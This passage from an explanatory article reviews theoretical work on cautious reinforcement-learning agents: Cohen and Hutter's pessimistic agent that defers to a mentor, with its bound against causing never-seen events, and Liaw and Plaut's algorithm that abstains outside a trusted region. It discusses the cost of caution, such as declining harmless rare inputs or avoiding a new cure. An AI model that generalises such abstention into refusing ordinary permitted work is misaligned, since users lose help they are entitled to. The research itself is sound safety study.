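With β = 0.85, the agent considers only A and B and takes the shortcut. With β = 0.95, it also considers C, under which the shortcut is a disaster, so it takes the usual route. With β = 0.99, it considers all four, and both routes have a worst case of zero, so it hands the decision to its mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. This rule also covers situations in which doing nothing is dangerous too, because it treats waiting as an action with its own worst case.

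The agent also asks the mentor at other times, more often when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than the pessimistic policy would. The probability of asking approaches zero as the agent learns, and in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor.

The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least:

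1 − (1 − β)/w

Here w is the agent's initial belief in one world-model, which matches the real world exactly until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. Before then, no evidence can favor the true model over this one. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps considering this model, and any action that would cause E has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then either chooses another action or calls the mentor.

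Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even think of it beforehand. This makes the theorem attractive for rare disasters, for which there are no training examples. But w can be tiny. If it is one in a million, β = 0.95 gives a negative bound, which guarantees nothing. A 99% guarantee at that w requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting the agent after a period in which the mentor acts, which would raise the agent's belief in the true model. Since w is a fixed fraction of that belief, it would rise too, but the fraction may be very small.

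The theorem assumes that the true world is one of the agent's models and that E is simple enough to recognise with those models' computing resources. Its protection also depends on the mentor, who can still cause E. The theorem applies equally to harmful and beneficial events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid a new disaster may also avoid a new cure until the mentor tries it.

The agent's main drawback is that it would need too much computation to run with a collection of models rich enough to describe the real world. The results about its performance also hold only in the limit, with no figure for how long learning takes. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of the benefits. They also cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

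### Abstaining without a mentor

Later theoretical papers, including two from 2025 by Plaut and colleagues, prove guarantees for idealised agents that ask a mentor only a limited number of times, in settings where some mistakes are irreversible. The experiments with digits, driving games and simulated robots did not involve language models either, so they are weak evidence about when an AI agent that browses the web or writes code would stop and ask its user.

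A mentor may also be unavailable. Liaw and Plaut point out that it may be impractical to give every deployed system a human supervisor, and that an agent may have to stay safe until help arrives. Their 2026 conference paper studies an agent that already has a policy that works well on familiar inputs. In each round, the agent either commits to that policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent observes the payoff of committing only in rounds when it commits.

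The paper measures how unfamiliar an input is by its distance from a central point where committing is known to be beneficial. It assumes that the reward for committing changes by at most L for each unit of distance, so nearby inputs have similar rewards. The agent's regret is the reward it would have earned by making the best choice in every round, minus what it did earn.

Two proofs show that caution is necessary and that it can't always succeed. In the first proof, committing earns 1 − L × distance, and extremely distant inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite. An agent that always commits in the first round, as many standard learning methods do, has infinite expected regret from that round alone. In the second proof, every input is very far away, so the agent can't safely find out whether committing is good or disastrous, and no algorithm can guarantee that its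 average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Liaw and Plaut propose an algorithm for the cases in between. It draws a trusted region around the central point and divides it into small cells. For T rounds, the radius of the region is the natural logarithm of T, which is 6.9 for a thousand rounds and 13.8 for a million. The agent then follows three rules:

- If the input is outside the region, abstain.
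- If the input is in a cell where committing has proved harmful, abstain.
- Otherwise, commit and record the reward.

A cell counts as harmful if its average reward is still below zero after the agent adds one margin for chance and another for differences within the cell. Suppose the average is −0.6 and the margins are 0.8 and 0.1. The total is +0.3, so the agent commits again. After more attempts, the margin for chance falls to 0.4, the total is −0.1, and the agent abstains in that cell from then on.

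The agent therefore readily tolerates mistakes inside the region. With L = 1 and a million rounds, a single mistake there can lose it about 14 points, which is small compared with what it could gain over all the rounds. Its caution comes almost entirely from the radius. A developer can adjust the radius, but the agent never extends it, even if committing goes well all the way to the edge. As a result, it always declines rare inputs beyond the edge, including harmless ones.

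The proof shows that average regret per round approaches zero if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed source. In a poster, Liaw and Plaut report simulations of up to 500,000 rounds. When extreme inputs were common, a standard learning method did badly, while their algorithm limited the losses by abstaining.

The guarantee is of little use for complicated inputs. If n numbers describe each input, halving the part of the bound that comes from learning inside the region takes 2^(n+2) times as many rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is 16 times as many for two numbers and 4,096 times as many for ten. For a photograph described by hundreds of features, the number of rounds would be far too large to be practical.

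The agent also needs to know L or a safe upper bound on it. If a dangerous input lies very close to a harmless one, as a Merkel cell carcinoma may lie close to basal cell carcinomas in a classifier's feature space, L has to be very large or the assumption fails. The algorithm also requires abstaining to be safe everywhere. A robot arm that can stop above an empty table may meet this condition, but a car that stops on a railway crossing does not.
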